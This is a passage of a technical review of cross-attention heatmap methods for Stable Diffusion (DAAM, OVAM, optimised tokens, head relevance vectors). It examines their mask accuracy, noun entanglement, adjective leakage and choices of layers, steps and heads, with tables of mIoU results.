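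The paper lists other limitations. Parsers make mistakes, although short captions are relatively easy to parse, and a different method of analysing grammar might have revealed different patterns. The COCO captions also describe concrete scenes, so the study provides little evidence about abstract words such as "love" and "dignity".

### A giraffe and a zebra

Nouns joined by "and" have an mIoU of 38.2, one of the lowest values in the table, probably because objects such as a cat and a dog usually occupy different parts of an image. Tang and colleagues still thought this was high for two separate objects and suspected entanglement, though the high baseline for unrelated words is a simpler explanation. They had noticed that Stable Diffusion often draws only one animal when given a prompt such as "a giraffe and a zebra", and they tested whether this happens more with similar nouns.

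They counted two nouns as similar if they were cohyponyms, or words in the same broader category. They sorted the names of COCO's 80 object types into categories using WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. For example, "giraffe" and "zebra" are both wild animals, and "fork" and "spoon" are both cutlery. The main text gives the number of nouns with at least one cohyponym as 28, but the appendix lists 42.

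All 1,000 prompts paired two nouns, as in "a giraffe and a zebra" or "a cake and a bus". Each prompt had an even chance of using similar or dissimilar nouns. Three annotators per image chose the objects in it from a list. The two nouns they chose most often became the image's label, and the image counted as correct if both nouns from the prompt were present.

Stable Diffusion drew both objects in 61 per cent of the images with dissimilar nouns and 52 per cent of those with similar nouns, a difference that was significant at the 99 per cent level in an exact test. The overlap between the two nouns' heatmaps differed far more than the accuracy did. With τ = 0.4, their masks had an mIoU of 46.7 for similar nouns and 22.9 for dissimilar ones.

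Overlap was a good predictor of failure:

| IoU of the two masks | Correct images, dissimilar nouns | Correct images, similar nouns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | 77.5% | 71.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 56.1% | 19.3% |
| 0.6 or more | 36% | 9.75% |

When the masks were well apart, it hardly mattered whether the nouns were similar. Similar nouns do worse mostly because their masks often overlap, and the model then rarely draws both objects.

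Tang and colleagues also averaged the overlap separately for correct and incorrect images. The mean was lowest, at 5.43, for dissimilar nouns in correct images and highest, at 60.9, for similar nouns in incorrect images. The other two means are 29.5 and 43.5, and the overall results indicate which group each belongs to. If 29.5 is the mean for similar nouns in correct images and 43.5 the mean for dissimilar nouns in incorrect ones, weighting the means by accuracy gives about 20 for all dissimilar nouns and 45 for all similar nouns, close to the reported 22.9 and 46.7. The opposite assignment gives about 15 and 52, which fits much worse. On the better-fitting assignment, incorrect images have 31 to 38 points more overlap than correct ones, while similar nouns have 17 to 24 points more than dissimilar ones. Overlap is therefore more closely connected with whether the model drew both objects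 than with whether the nouns were alike.

It is less clear whether the overlap causes an animal to go missing or results from it. If the model draws a giraffe and no zebra, the word "zebra" still has a heatmap, which will overlap with the giraffe's because the giraffe is the animal in the picture that looks most like a zebra. Alternatively, the two words may compete for the same patch early in generation, so that the patch develops into one animal and the other is never drawn. A heatmap summed over all the denoising steps can't distinguish these cases.

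Similar text vectors could contribute to both. "Giraffe" and "zebra" occur in similar captions, so their vectors are probably close, and the result from *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* implies that their maps would then be alike from the first step. Similar vectors can't be the whole explanation, because the masks of similar nouns overlapped much less in the images where both objects appeared.

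Attempts to reduce overlap provide some evidence that it does harm. In *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem*, Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2024) considered whether an object goes missing because its word gets too little cross-attention, because that attention is too widely spread, or because the word's map overlaps with another word's. They found that weak and widely spread attention can contribute, but named overlap as the root cause.

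They then changed the image grid slightly during generation to push the maps of different objects apart. Their most effective method increased the distance between the maps' centres of mass. They report that, compared with the best existing methods, it raised the rate at which the model drew all the objects by about 7 per cent for prompts with two objects and by more than 17 per cent for prompts with three. One of the methods they compared it with was Attend-and-Excite, which instead strengthens attention to the most neglected word.

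A method that targets overlap does better than one that targets weak attention, which suggests that overlap is not only a symptom of the missing zebra. But the intervention doesn't isolate attention as the cause, because it alters the unfinished image, and a change that makes some patch look more like a zebra will also draw the map for "zebra" towards that patch.

### Rusty shovels and coloured cars

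To investigate the broad masks of adjectives, Tang and colleagues changed the adjective in a prompt and looked at the effect on the background. Changing a word normally changes the whole composition, so they kept the layout fixed with a method from Hertz and colleagues, which saves the attention weights from one prompt, here the one with "rusty", and reuses them for the others.

This keeps the weights A in the formula output = AV and changes only the value vectors V. Each image location gives each prompt position the same weight as before, but the position that held "rusty" now holds "wooden". If the weights for that position were limited to the shovel, changing its value vector would directly affect only the shovel.

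They tried three prompts with three adjectives each:

- In "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the heatmap for "rusty" covered much of the image, and the shed was not clean. With "metallic" the shed became grey, and with "wooden" it became wooden.
- For a ball rolling down a hill, "bumpy" gave rugged ground, "smooth" gave flatter ground and "spiky" gave blades of grass.
- For a car driving down the streets, "blue", "green" and "red" each tinted the surroundings. They show the backgrounds with the car cropped out and the colours exaggerated.

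These nine images illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is. Tang and colleagues say one could measure the additional green in the background, but they don't report a measurement. They also point out that the effect isn't always a fault, because rusty shovels probably belong in rusty places.

The experiment also doesn't show how the shed came to look wooden. Even with the attention weights fixed, changing the adjective in "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" also changes the vector of every later token, including "shed" and the end token. Suppose that a location on the shed wall gives a weight of 0.01 to the adjective and 0.03 to "shed", and that the swap changes the adjective's value vector by a length of 2 and that of "shed" by a length of 1. The change through the adjective then has a size of 0.02, and the change through "shed" has a size of 0.03. In this invented case,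 most of the wooden look comes through the word "shed", and the adjective's heatmap doesn't measure that contribution. Self-attention could then spread the wooden look further across the image.

Several later papers on misplaced attributes disagree about which route matters more. Their usual example is a prompt with two coloured objects, where the colour of one also appears on the other. *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (2023) attributes this leakage to a mismatch between the prompt's grammar and the way the image model links words to places. It treats cross-attention as one of the causes and proposes steering the attention maps during generation to follow the grammar.

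*Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) argues against that explanation. Its method runs noun phrases through the text encoder separately, so that each noun's vector contains only its own adjectives, and adds the results to the value vectors. In one of its examples, colour from "yellow" no longer leaked to the wrong object, although the attention maps kept much the same shape as in ordinary Stable Diffusion. The paper concludes that a misplaced map for "yellow" was not the critical reason for the leak. This is also only one example, but it tests the explanation directly because mainly the values changed.

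*Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing* (2024) makes the same argument about the end token, and argues that even a perfect attention map fails if the text vectors are mixed up. The paper reviews an earlier method that, for the prompt "a yellow cat and a white dog", replaces the end token's vector with the one from "a cat and a dog", which carries no colour information.

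A variant of the shovel experiment could show whether the adjective's own vector changes the background. It would replace only the vector at the adjective's position and keep every other vector from the "rusty" prompt. Any wood in the background would then have to come from the adjective's attention weights, or from self-attention spreading it afterwards. Tang and colleagues did not try this, so the broad heatmap for "rusty" and the changing shed may have separate causes.

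### Verbs and modifiers in later models

Later studies of verb maps have mostly used video generators, where an action is visible as movement. *Attention of a Kiss* (2025) examined the video model Wan and found that the attention for "kiss" clustered around the two people's lips and faces, though it was less precise than the attention for physical objects. This is a single qualitative example, but it shows that a verb's map can cover only part of the people involved, whereas the averages for Stable Diffusion suggest a mask that contains most of the subject and extends beyond it.

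In *MATRIX*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison with CogVideoX, a model that generates video from a starting image and a prompt. CogVideoX has no separate cross-attention layers, but its attention still includes a weight for each word at each location. They built a collection of 11,000 videos with masks that track each person and object across frames. They compared each noun's map with the mask of the thing it names, and each verb's map with the combined area of its subject and object.

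That choice gives the verb "eats" a rough outline that covers both the woman and the pizza. Jin and colleagues found that the maps of verbs lined up with this area, most clearly in a few of the model's 42 layers. In those layers, the match was closer for videos that showed the interaction correctly than for those that did not. This agrees with the finding that a verb's heatmap covers both its subject and its object.

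Jin and colleagues' score adds up the attention inside the mask and ignores the attention outside it. It doesn't measure spread, so their result doesn't confirm that attention for verbs also extends to their surroundings. A map with a weight of 0.02 everywhere would score 20 on a mask of 1,000 locations, and so would a map with 0.02 inside the mask and zero outside. Larger masks also contain more attention, and the combined area of a subject and an object is at least as large as either one alone.

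Jin and colleagues write that modifiers such as adjectives tend to attend to the same region as their noun, which conflicts with the results for Stable Diffusion. They give no figures for this, but they used it as a reason to average the modifiers' maps with the noun's map, so any attention from "red" to the street would have become part of the map for the car.

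## Heatmaps for words that are not in the prompt

DAAM can only draw heatmaps for words in the prompt, and prompts rarely name everything in the picture. Researchers often use photograph captions as prompts, and these omit objects or call them by names that differ from the photograph's labels. *Dataset Diffusion* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph labelled with a bicycle, a backpack and a bottle, whose caption is "A bike leaning against a sign in Scotland". The caption omits the backpack and the bottle, and uses "bike" instead of "bicycle".

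Marcos-Manchón and colleagues removed this restriction with Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps (OVAM). In their example, the prompt "monkey with hat walking" doesn't mention a mouth, but OVAM can still draw a heatmap for "mouth" that highlights the monkey's mouth.

### Keys from a second prompt

Stable Diffusion generates the image from one text as usual, and OVAM makes heatmaps for the words in a second text, called the attribution prompt. The text encoder converts the attribution prompt into vectors, and the key matrix of each cross-attention layer converts those vectors into keys. OVAM compares these keys with the queries computed for the image locations during generation.

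Let X be the text vectors of the generating prompt and X′ those of the attribution prompt. Let Q_i,t be the queries at layer i and denoising step t, and W_i the layer's key matrix. Then

K′_i = X′W_i

A′_i,t = softmax(Q_i,t K′_iᵀ/√d)

D_k = Σ_i Σ_t Σ_h resize(A′_i,t,h,k)

where h is the attention head and k the word in the attribution prompt.

If the two prompts are identical, then X′ = X, so the keys K′ are the model's own keys and the weights A′ are the weights it used to draw the image. D_k is then DAAM's heatmap, except that OVAM resizes the maps with bilinear interpolation, which uses the four nearest values instead of sixteen.

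The attribution prompt supplies keys but no value vectors, so it can't alter the image. Once the queries are available, a user can compute heatmaps for any number of words on the same image.

As in DAAM, each weight is a share of a total, but the total now covers the tokens of the attribution prompt. Suppose that at a location on the monkey's mouth the scaled scores are 4.0 for the start token and 2.5 for "mouth". Ignoring the end token, the weight of "mouth" is e^2.5/(e^4.0 + e^2.5) = 12.18/66.78, or 0.18. On the monkey's back, where "mouth" might score 0.5, the weight is 0.03. Adding another word with a score of 2.0 to the attribution prompt would lower the first weight to 0.16. If the attribution prompt were a single vector with no start token, its weight would be 1 everywhere and the map would be flat.

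Nguyen and colleagues had already used a second text in this way in 2023. It named the objects in the image and was used only to extract the maps. But they also appended the same names to the generating prompt to make the model draw every object, so the mapped words had influenced the image. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues did not require the mapped words to be in the generating prompt.

The method depends on text vectors that stay fixed during generation. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) points out that newer models that update the text vectors at every layer have no ready-made vector for a word outside the prompt.

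### A map without an influence

The word "mouth" had no influence on the picture of the monkey, because its value vectors never entered the U-Net. The heatmap shows where the queries match the key for "mouth", which locates the concept in the picture but doesn't show what caused the mouth to appear. If any word in the prompt is responsible for the mouth, it is probably "monkey".

A word in the prompt changes the image from the first cross-attention layer onwards, and so changes the later queries. OVAM computes weights for "mouth" without letting the word affect the image, so they are not the attention that "mouth" would have received if it had been in the prompt.

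This also matters for DAAM, because the two methods give the same numbers for a word in the prompt. Those numbers depend on how well queries match keys, regardless of how the word's value vector then affects the image. If heatmaps fit objects equally well whether or not the model received the word, a good fit is weak evidence that the word influenced the object.

### Tests with and without the word in the prompt

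Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tested OVAM on two sets of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both use the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The first set, VOC-sim, has 600 images, 30 per class, from prompts such as "A photograph of a car". The second, COCO-cap, uses 1,100 COCO captions that involve one of these classes, and its scenes are more complex. Three annotators outlined the main object in each image and discarded images without a clear one. The score is per-class IoU averaged over the 20 classes.

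For OVAM, the attribution prompt was always "A photograph of a" followed by the class name. DAAM can't produce a heatmap for a class name that is missing from the caption, so the OVAM paper modified it to take its keys from an attribution prompt too. On VOC-sim, DAAM scored 66.2 mIoU and OVAM scored 70.4. On COCO-cap, DAAM scored 48.4 and OVAM scored 58.2.

OVAM outperforms DAAM only because of two clean-up stages that DAAM lacks. In the first, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues sum the self-attention weights from the 64×64 layers into one map, presumably of how much attention each location receives from all the others. They rescale this map to run from 0.85 to 1, multiply the heatmap by it, and apply the usual threshold of 0.4 of the maximum to get a mask. The second stage passes the mask through a conditional random field, an algorithm that needs no training and adjusts the mask so that neighbouring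 pixels of similar colour tend to receive the same label.

| Clean-up of OVAM's masks | VOC-sim | COCO-cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 48.4 |
| Self-attention only | 67.7 | 55.0 |
| Conditional random field only | 68.4 | 50.7 |
| Both | 70.4 | 58.2 |

Without any clean-up, OVAM's scores are exactly DAAM's, as the equations imply. What OVAM itself adds is the choice of words.

This version of self-attention clean-up is mild, since it can lower a heatmap value by at most 15 per cent relative to the others. Nguyen and colleagues instead multiply the heatmap four times by the full table of self-attention weights between locations, which spreads high values to similar-looking parts of the object. They judged their masks by training a segmentation model on them, and the multiplication raised that model's score on VOC photographs from 44.8 to 61.0 mIoU.

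Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also split the COCO-cap results by whether the caption contained the class name, which is relevant to the question about attribution. OVAM scored 58.3 with the name and 58.4 without it, while DAAM scored 48.7 and 48.1. Individual classes differed more, but in both directions. OVAM's IoU for aeroplanes was 53.6 with the name and 77.8 without it, while for boats it was 53.4 with the name and 46.0 without it.

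The heatmap for "person" fits people about as well when the word is not in the prompt as when it is. But a caption without "person" usually contains "man" or another word for the same thing, whose vector is probably similar. The test therefore shows that the exact word is unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence about objects that the prompt only implies, such as the mouth.

### Learning a better word

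Some class names give poor heatmaps. On COCO-cap, DAAM reached an IoU of 83.0 for cats and 82.6 for buses, but only 33.8 for bicycles, 31.9 for boats, 30.6 for aeroplanes and 22.7 for people. OVAM's clean-up helped with bicycles and aeroplanes but not with people, for whom the IoU was 19.7.

One remedy is to try other words, such as "man" for "person". Marcos-Manchón and colleagues instead search for the best text vector directly, which they call token optimisation. For cars, the procedure is as follows:

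1. They generate one image from the prompt "A photograph of a car" and outline the car by hand.
2. They take two vectors from the encoded prompt, the one for "car" and the one for the start token. The second becomes a background token, because the start token's attention tends to fall on the background.
3. OVAM computes a heatmap for each vector and enlarges both to 512×512.
4. A loss function measures how far the "car" heatmap is from the outline and how far the background heatmap is from everything outside it.
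5. Gradient descent adjusts both vectors slightly to reduce the loss. After 500 rounds, which take less than a minute on one graphics processor, they keep the best pair.

The loss is binary cross-entropy, which for a pixel with heatmap value p is −ln p if the pixel belongs to the token's region and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. A pixel on the car has a loss of 0.11 if its value is 0.9 and 2.30 if its value is 0.1. The formula requires values between 0 and 1, so the sum over maps presumably becomes an average at this stage.

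With only two tokens, the weight of the class token at a location is 1/(1 + e^(b − c)), where c and b are the scaled scores of the class and background tokens. The weight depends only on the difference between the scores, so training can improve the class map by changing either token's vector. The start token, which takes most of the attention in an ordinary prompt, is no longer present in its original form.

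Tang and colleagues had ruled out gradients because computing them would take a separate backward pass for every pixel at every step. Here the loss is a single number, so each round takes one backward pass. Because the queries are fixed, that pass involves only the softmax and the key matrices. The procedure adjusts 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers and leaves Stable Diffusion unchanged.

*SLiMe* (Khani, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, 2023) had earlier learned text vectors from one annotated image. It fitted both cross-attention and self-attention maps to a mask, with one vector for each region, such as a part of a face. It kept the background vector fixed because optimising it gave worse results, and included Stable Diffusion's own training loss to keep the learned vectors close to those the model had been trained on. OVAM's loss has no such term, so an optimised token might not generate a sensible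 picture. Later work such as *ASIA* (2025) learns one token per object part from a few annotated images.

### What the optimised tokens gained

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tried their 20 optimised tokens in OVAM and in four other methods. Besides DAAM, these were:

- Attn2Mask, from Yoshihashi, Otsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Limits of Diffusion-Synthetic Training with Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*. It averages the attention maps of a class's synonyms and applies a conditional random field. No public code existed, so Marcos-Manchón and colleagues wrote their own version, which reads the maps at a single denoising step.
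- DatasetDM, from Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DatasetDM*. It trains an additional network on about 100 hand-labelled images to produce masks from the attention maps and other features of the U-Net.
- Grounded Diffusion, from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Open-vocabulary Object Segmentation with Diffusion Models*. It also trains an additional network, but on masks that an existing object detector, Mask R-CNN, drew on generated images.

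| Method | VOC-sim, class name | VOC-sim, optimised token | COCO-cap, class name | COCO-cap, optimised token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | 66.2 | 79.7 | 48.4 | 66.1 |
| Attn2Mask | 68.7 | 81.9 | 55.0 | 66.1 |
| OVAM | 70.4 | 82.5 | 58.2 | 69.2 |
| DatasetDM | 80.3 | 80.6 | 59.3 | 60.5 |
| Grounded Diffusion | 62.1 | 86.6 | 50.2 | 73.3 |

The abstract gives 52.1 as the starting score of the best method, Grounded Diffusion, but this seems to be an error. The conclusion reports a gain of 24.5 points, which fits a starting score of 62.1.

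VOC-sim partly repeats a test by Li and colleagues, in which DAAM scored between 63 and 65 on images with one object, close to its 66.2 on VOC-sim. Li and colleagues' own network, Grounded Diffusion, did far better in their test, scoring 90.3 on classes from its training and 83.1 on new ones. It had an advantage because it had learned from Mask R-CNN, the same detector that produced the hand-checked masks used as correct answers. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues attribute Grounded Diffusion's low score on VOC-sim to a few classes whose names didn't match the intended objects.

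With DAAM, the optimised tokens helped most where the class name had worked worst. The IoU rose from 22.7 to 56.9 for people, from 33.8 to 67.2 for bicycles and from 31.9 to 61.2 for boats, but only from 83.0 to 83.6 for cats. The class names and the optimised tokens were tested on the same images and queries, so the queries already contained the information about where the people were, and the word "person" was a poor key for retrieving it. A low score for a class name therefore doesn't show that the model fails to separate the object from its surroundings.

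For the three methods that use the attention maps directly, some of the gain may come from other changes. Optimised tokens compete with a trained background token, and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues raised the threshold for them to 0.8, from 0.4 in DAAM and OVAM and 0.5 in Attn2Mask. They don't report a score for the untrained pair of vectors at its own best threshold, which would separate these effects. Grounded Diffusion gives clearer evidence, because its trained network takes the class vector as input and produces the mask itself. Replacing that vector raised its IoU on COCO-cap from 51.8 to 79.1 for people and from 30.8 to 67.1 for boats.

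The learned tokens make better masks but not better attributions. If "person" received most of its attention on faces, a heatmap limited to the face would correctly show where the word's attention fell, even though its IoU with the whole body would be low. The optimised token covers the body because its training rewarded that, and it is a vector that no prompt contains. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues accordingly list OVAM with optimised tokens among the methods that need additional training, even though they train on only one outlined image per class. The results therefore don't show how much a token depends on which image they picked.

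All of these scores are for generated images with one main object. In *MAVISEG*, Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2026) tested OVAM on photographs from VOC and measured only 24.8 mIoU. They found that each map was informative on its own but that maps for different concepts were not comparable.

### Training segmentation models on the masks

Outlining objects in photographs by hand is expensive, and a generator that produces both images and their masks could replace some of that work. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues generated images from 20,000 COCO captions and used the optimised tokens to draw a mask of the main object in each. They removed the 30 per cent of images in each class that least matched the class name according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. They also removed images whose mask covered less than 5 or more than 95 per cent of the area, leaving 13,484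 images.

They trained two standard segmentation models, UPerNet and Mask2Former, on these images and then trained them further on VOC photographs. The models extract visual features with ResNet-50 or Swin-B, the stronger of the two networks. The scores are mIoU on VOC's validation photographs.

| Model | Generated images only | 11,500 photographs only | Generated images, then 5,000 photographs | Generated images, then 11,500 photographs |
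|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 54.3 | 54.4 | 58.1 |
| Mask2Former, ResNet-50 | 41.5 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 70.5 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-B | 53.5 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 83.8 |

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues conclude that the generated images can replace half of the photographs, since the second and third columns of scores are almost equal. But they don't report what the models score with 5,000 photographs alone. If those scores were already close to 54, 70 and 83, the generated images would have contributed little. They also report an improvement of up to 6.9 per cent from adding generated images to the full set of photographs. That figure is the relative gain for UPerNet, which improved by 3.8 points. The two Mask2Former models improved by 0.8 and 1.0 points.

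In a smaller experiment that isolates the effect of the tokens, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues trained UPerNet on 1,000 generated images per method, without photographs. Optimised tokens raised its score from 27.5 to 32.5 with DAAM's masks, from 30.0 to 36.1 with OVAM's, from 34.0 to 35.5 with DatasetDM's and from 23.5 to 34.9 with Grounded Diffusion's. The better masks produced better models, but for every method except DatasetDM, the models' scores improved less than the masks' scores.

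Other groups obtained much higher scores by training on generated images alone. Nguyen and colleagues reached 61.6 mIoU on the same validation photographs with 40,000 images, and Yoshihashi and colleagues reached 62.2 on VOC, both with models built on ResNet-50. Their segmentation models and training methods differed from OVAM's, so the masks may not explain the gap. OVAM's training masks cover only the main object, which probably lowers its score. If a picture of a dog also shows its owner, the owner is labeled as background, and the model learns to miss people.

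## Which attention heads, layers and steps to include

DAAM and OVAM sum all the cross-attention maps, including those that spread over the whole picture, so a sum of fewer maps might fit an object better. Three groups have tested this by leaving maps out and comparing the resulting masks with object outlines. Tang and colleagues found that every layer and step helps, but the two later groups got equally good or better masks from only some of the maps.

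### Adding layers and steps in order

Tang and colleagues generated images from 500 COCO captions and scored the heatmaps against hand-drawn outlines, counting only nouns among COCO's 80 object types. The full DAAM heatmap with τ = 0.4 scored 62.8 mIoU. To test the denoising steps, they summed the maps from the first step alone, then from progressively more steps, up to all 30. They also did this in reverse, starting from the last step.

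They tested the layers in the same way, starting with the coarsest grids and adding finer ones in one series, and doing the reverse in the other. They concluded that all steps and layers improve the masks and that summing over all of them is necessary.

Because the order is fixed, the two series in the layer test cover only five of the seven possible combinations of grid sizes (16×16, 32×32 and 64×64). They omit the 32×32 layers alone and the combination of only the 16×16 and 64×64 layers. Without that second combination, the test can't show whether the 32×32 layers still help once the heatmap includes the other two sizes.

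### All seven combinations of grid sizes

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tested every combination with OVAM on their two sets of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives mIoU for the masks after the self-attention clean-up and the conditional random field.

| Layers included | VOC-sim, class name | VOC-sim, optimised token | COCO-cap, class name | COCO-cap, optimised token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
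| 16×16 | 71.5 | 78.9 | 57.0 | 68.2 |
| 32×32 | 30.5 | 71.7 | 16.1 | 56.0 |
| 64×64 | 40.2 | 43.5 | 26.2 | 24.4 |
| 16×16 and 32×32 | 67.0 | 80.7 | 53.5 | 68.2 |
| 16×16 and 64×64 | 70.5 | 82.2 | 60.3 | 70.3 |
| 32×32 and 64×64 | 50.5 | 74.9 | 37.2 | 53.6 |
| All three | 70.4 | 82.5 | 58.2 | 69.2 |

With class names, the 16×16 layers alone do about as well as the full sum. They score 1.1 points higher on VOC-sim and 1.2 points lower on COCO-cap, while layers of the other two sizes do badly alone. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues attribute this to the 16×16 layers being deeper in the U-Net, where it mainly processes meaning.

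Adding the 32×32 layers lowers the score if the sum already includes the 16×16 layers. Adding them to the 16×16 layers alone lowers the score by 4.5 points on VOC-sim and 3.5 on COCO-cap. Adding them to the 16×16 and 64×64 layers makes almost no difference on VOC-sim but lowers the COCO-cap score by 2.1 points. Neither of the two series of Tang and colleagues included the best combination for COCO-cap, 16×16 with 64×64.

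In the same scores, the order of adding layers can hide such a loss. Adding them from fine to coarse raises the VOC-sim score for class names each time, from 40.2 to 50.5 to 70.4, so every layer seems to help. Adding them from coarse to fine lowers the score from 71.5 to 67.0, and it then recovers only to 70.4.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Tang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.0, did not clean up their masks, and outlined every countable noun, including small objects, for which a fine grid should matter more. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues scored only the main object in each image, and their clean-up sharpens the edges that a coarse grid blurs. But their results mean that "all layers contribute" is a finding about one model and one test, so it isn't a general reason to include every layer.

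A layer's score also depends on the word. With optimised tokens, the score for the 32×32 layers alone rises from 30.5 to 71.7 on VOC-sim, so the low score is partly due to the class name, as it was for "person". Both series rise throughout on VOC-sim with these tokens, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' conclusion. One likely reason is that Marcos-Manchón and colleagues trained the tokens on the sum over all layers, which favours tokens that work in all of them together. On COCO-cap, however, leaving out the 32×32 layers still gives the best result, by 1.1 points.

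Neither study tested the 8×8 layers as a separate group.

### Denoising steps

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues compared maps from a single step, from all steps up to a certain point, and from all steps after it. Summing over all steps gave the best masks, which agrees with Tang and colleagues. With optimised tokens, however, step 12 of 30 alone did about as well. The outlines in the maps have probably settled by then, since Yi and colleagues found that they resemble those of the finished image early on.

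Another of their results suggests that a single step may also be enough for class names. Their version of Attn2Mask uses only step 50 of 100. The most similar method that uses every step is OVAM with the conditional random field but without self-attention clean-up.

| Steps included | VOC-sim, class name | VOC-sim, optimised token | COCO-cap, class name | COCO-cap, optimised token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
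| Step 50 of 100 (Attn2Mask) | 68.7 | 81.9 | 55.0 | 66.1 |
| All 30 steps (OVAM) | 68.4 | 81.9 | 50.7 | 69.0 |

The comparison is rough, because the images come from separate runs and the thresholds for class names differ. The full sum is clearly ahead in only one column. Summing over all steps is a safe default, but most of the information about an object's position seems to be available halfway through.

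Summing over steps also hides when a word's attention settled and whether it moved across the image. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (July 2026) describes an interactive tool that keeps DAAM's maps for each of 30 steps separate, so a user can see how the attention for "bird" narrows and where it overlaps with the attention for "branch".

### Scoring attention heads for a concept

Grouping maps by grid size or step still mixes many attention heads. Stable Diffusion v1 has 16 cross-attention layers with eight heads each, and the heads within a layer can behave very differently. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to score all 128 heads for a given concept, such as animals or colours. The scores for a concept make up its head relevance vector.

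They used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to choose 34 visual concepts and ten words for each. The words for Animals include "dog" and "elephant", and those for Material include "wood" and "glass". They then generated 2,100 images with 50 denoising steps each. At every step, they did the following for each attention head:

1. They picked one word at random for each concept and computed its key, leaving out the start and end tokens.
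2. They compared the 34 keys with the queries from the image in progress, which gave each word an attention weight at every location. As in OVAM, these words had no effect on the image.
3. They averaged each word's weight over all locations.
4. They gave one point to the concept whose word had the highest average.

The points from each head therefore total 2,100 × 50 = 105,000. If Animals received 21,000 points from one head and 1,050 from another, the first head would count as twenty times as relevant to animals. Finally, each concept's vector was rescaled so that its 128 values average 1.

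They counted points instead of adding up the weights because the heads' scores differ in scale. Before the softmax, the average size of the scores ranged from 0.51 in one head to 4.11 in another. Large scores tend to produce uneven weights. If one word scores 4 and two others score 0, the softmax gives them weights of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. If the first word scores only 0.5, the weights are 0.45, 0.27 and 0.27. Adding up the weights would therefore favour the heads with large scores.

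DAAM adds up the weights, so the same imbalance probably affects its heatmaps. But the average size of the scores is only a rough guide to how uneven the weights are, because a head that scored every word at 4 would still weight them all equally.

How relevant a head is to a concept seems to change little during generation. Park and colleagues also calculated a separate vector for each concept at each of the 50 steps. When they plotted the 1,700 vectors by similarity, these grouped by concept but not by step. The same selection of heads can therefore be used at every step.

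To test whether the vectors identify heads that matter to the image, Park and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention weights for the ordinary words by −2, one head after another, so that each altered head subtracted twice what it would normally have added. In an image of a copper object, the copper had disappeared once they had altered the 11 heads most relevant to Material. When they started with the least relevant heads, the copper remained visible until they had altered 71.

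They repeated the test on more images and used CLIP to measure how well each image still matched the concept. For six concepts, they calculated the area between the curves for the two orders, which is larger when the order of the heads makes more difference. The area averaged 10.1 for the order given by the head relevance vectors and 0.6 for random orders. The advantage was less certain for some concepts, such as Material, where one of the three random orders reached 5.9, close to the 6.6 for the relevance order.

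This is good evidence that the high-scoring heads help produce the concept, but it doesn't show that they locate it well. Step 3 averages over the entire image, so a head can score highly for Animals even if its map for "dog" is blurred or misplaced.

### Thirty heads out of 128

In 2026, Park and colleagues tested whether the relevant heads also give better masks. They generated 100 images with Stable Diffusion v1.4, ten for each of ten animals, from prompts such as "photo of a monkey". For each image, they built one heatmap from all 128 heads, as DAAM does, and another from the 30 heads with the highest scores for Animals. They compared the resulting masks with those from Grounded-SAM. The table gives mIoU on a scale of 0 to 100.

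| τ | All 128 heads (DAAM) | 20 most relevant | 30 most relevant | 40 most relevant | 30 least relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 66.5 |
| 0.4 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 77.7 | 74.1 | 61.7 |
| 0.5 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 63.2 | 46.5 |

Using the 30 most relevant heads beats DAAM at every threshold, but by only about 2 points at τ = 0.4. Park and colleagues chose 30 because it scored best on these same 100 images, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Using either 20 or 40 heads does worse than DAAM at τ = 0.4, so the method would be hard to rely on for new images.

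The threshold explains part of this erratic pattern. Raising τ can only remove pixels from a mask, and the scores for 20 and 40 heads fall steadily as τ rises, so their masks are probably already too small by 0.4. If each selection uses the best of the three thresholds, 20 heads score 74.4, 30 score 77.7, 40 score 76.7 and all 128 score 75.4, so 40 heads also do slightly better than DAAM. Park and colleagues did not try thresholds below 0.3, which might suit the smaller selection better.

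The difference between the most and least relevant heads is much larger, at 16 points for τ = 0.4 and 11 points when each set uses its best threshold. Choosing the number of heads on the test images is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Heads that respond more often to animal words seem to locate animals better, at least in these images. But the least relevant heads still reach 66.5 at their best threshold, so their heatmaps also contain some information about where the animal is.

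The study does not compare the selected heads with 30 randomly chosen ones, which would show how much of the gain comes from relevance. It also does not report which layers the selected heads belong to. If most of them worked on 16×16 grids, the result might largely repeat what Marcos-Manchón and colleagues found about layers. Comparing relevant and irrelevant heads within the same grid size would separate the effect of relevance from that of grid size.

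The images are also easy, because each prompt names one animal and nothing else, so the heatmap has no second object to include by mistake. In "a giraffe and a zebra", both words would use the same 30 heads, so selecting heads for Animals might not help to tell the two apart. Grounded-SAM's errors at the edges of the animals could also explain part of a 2-point difference.

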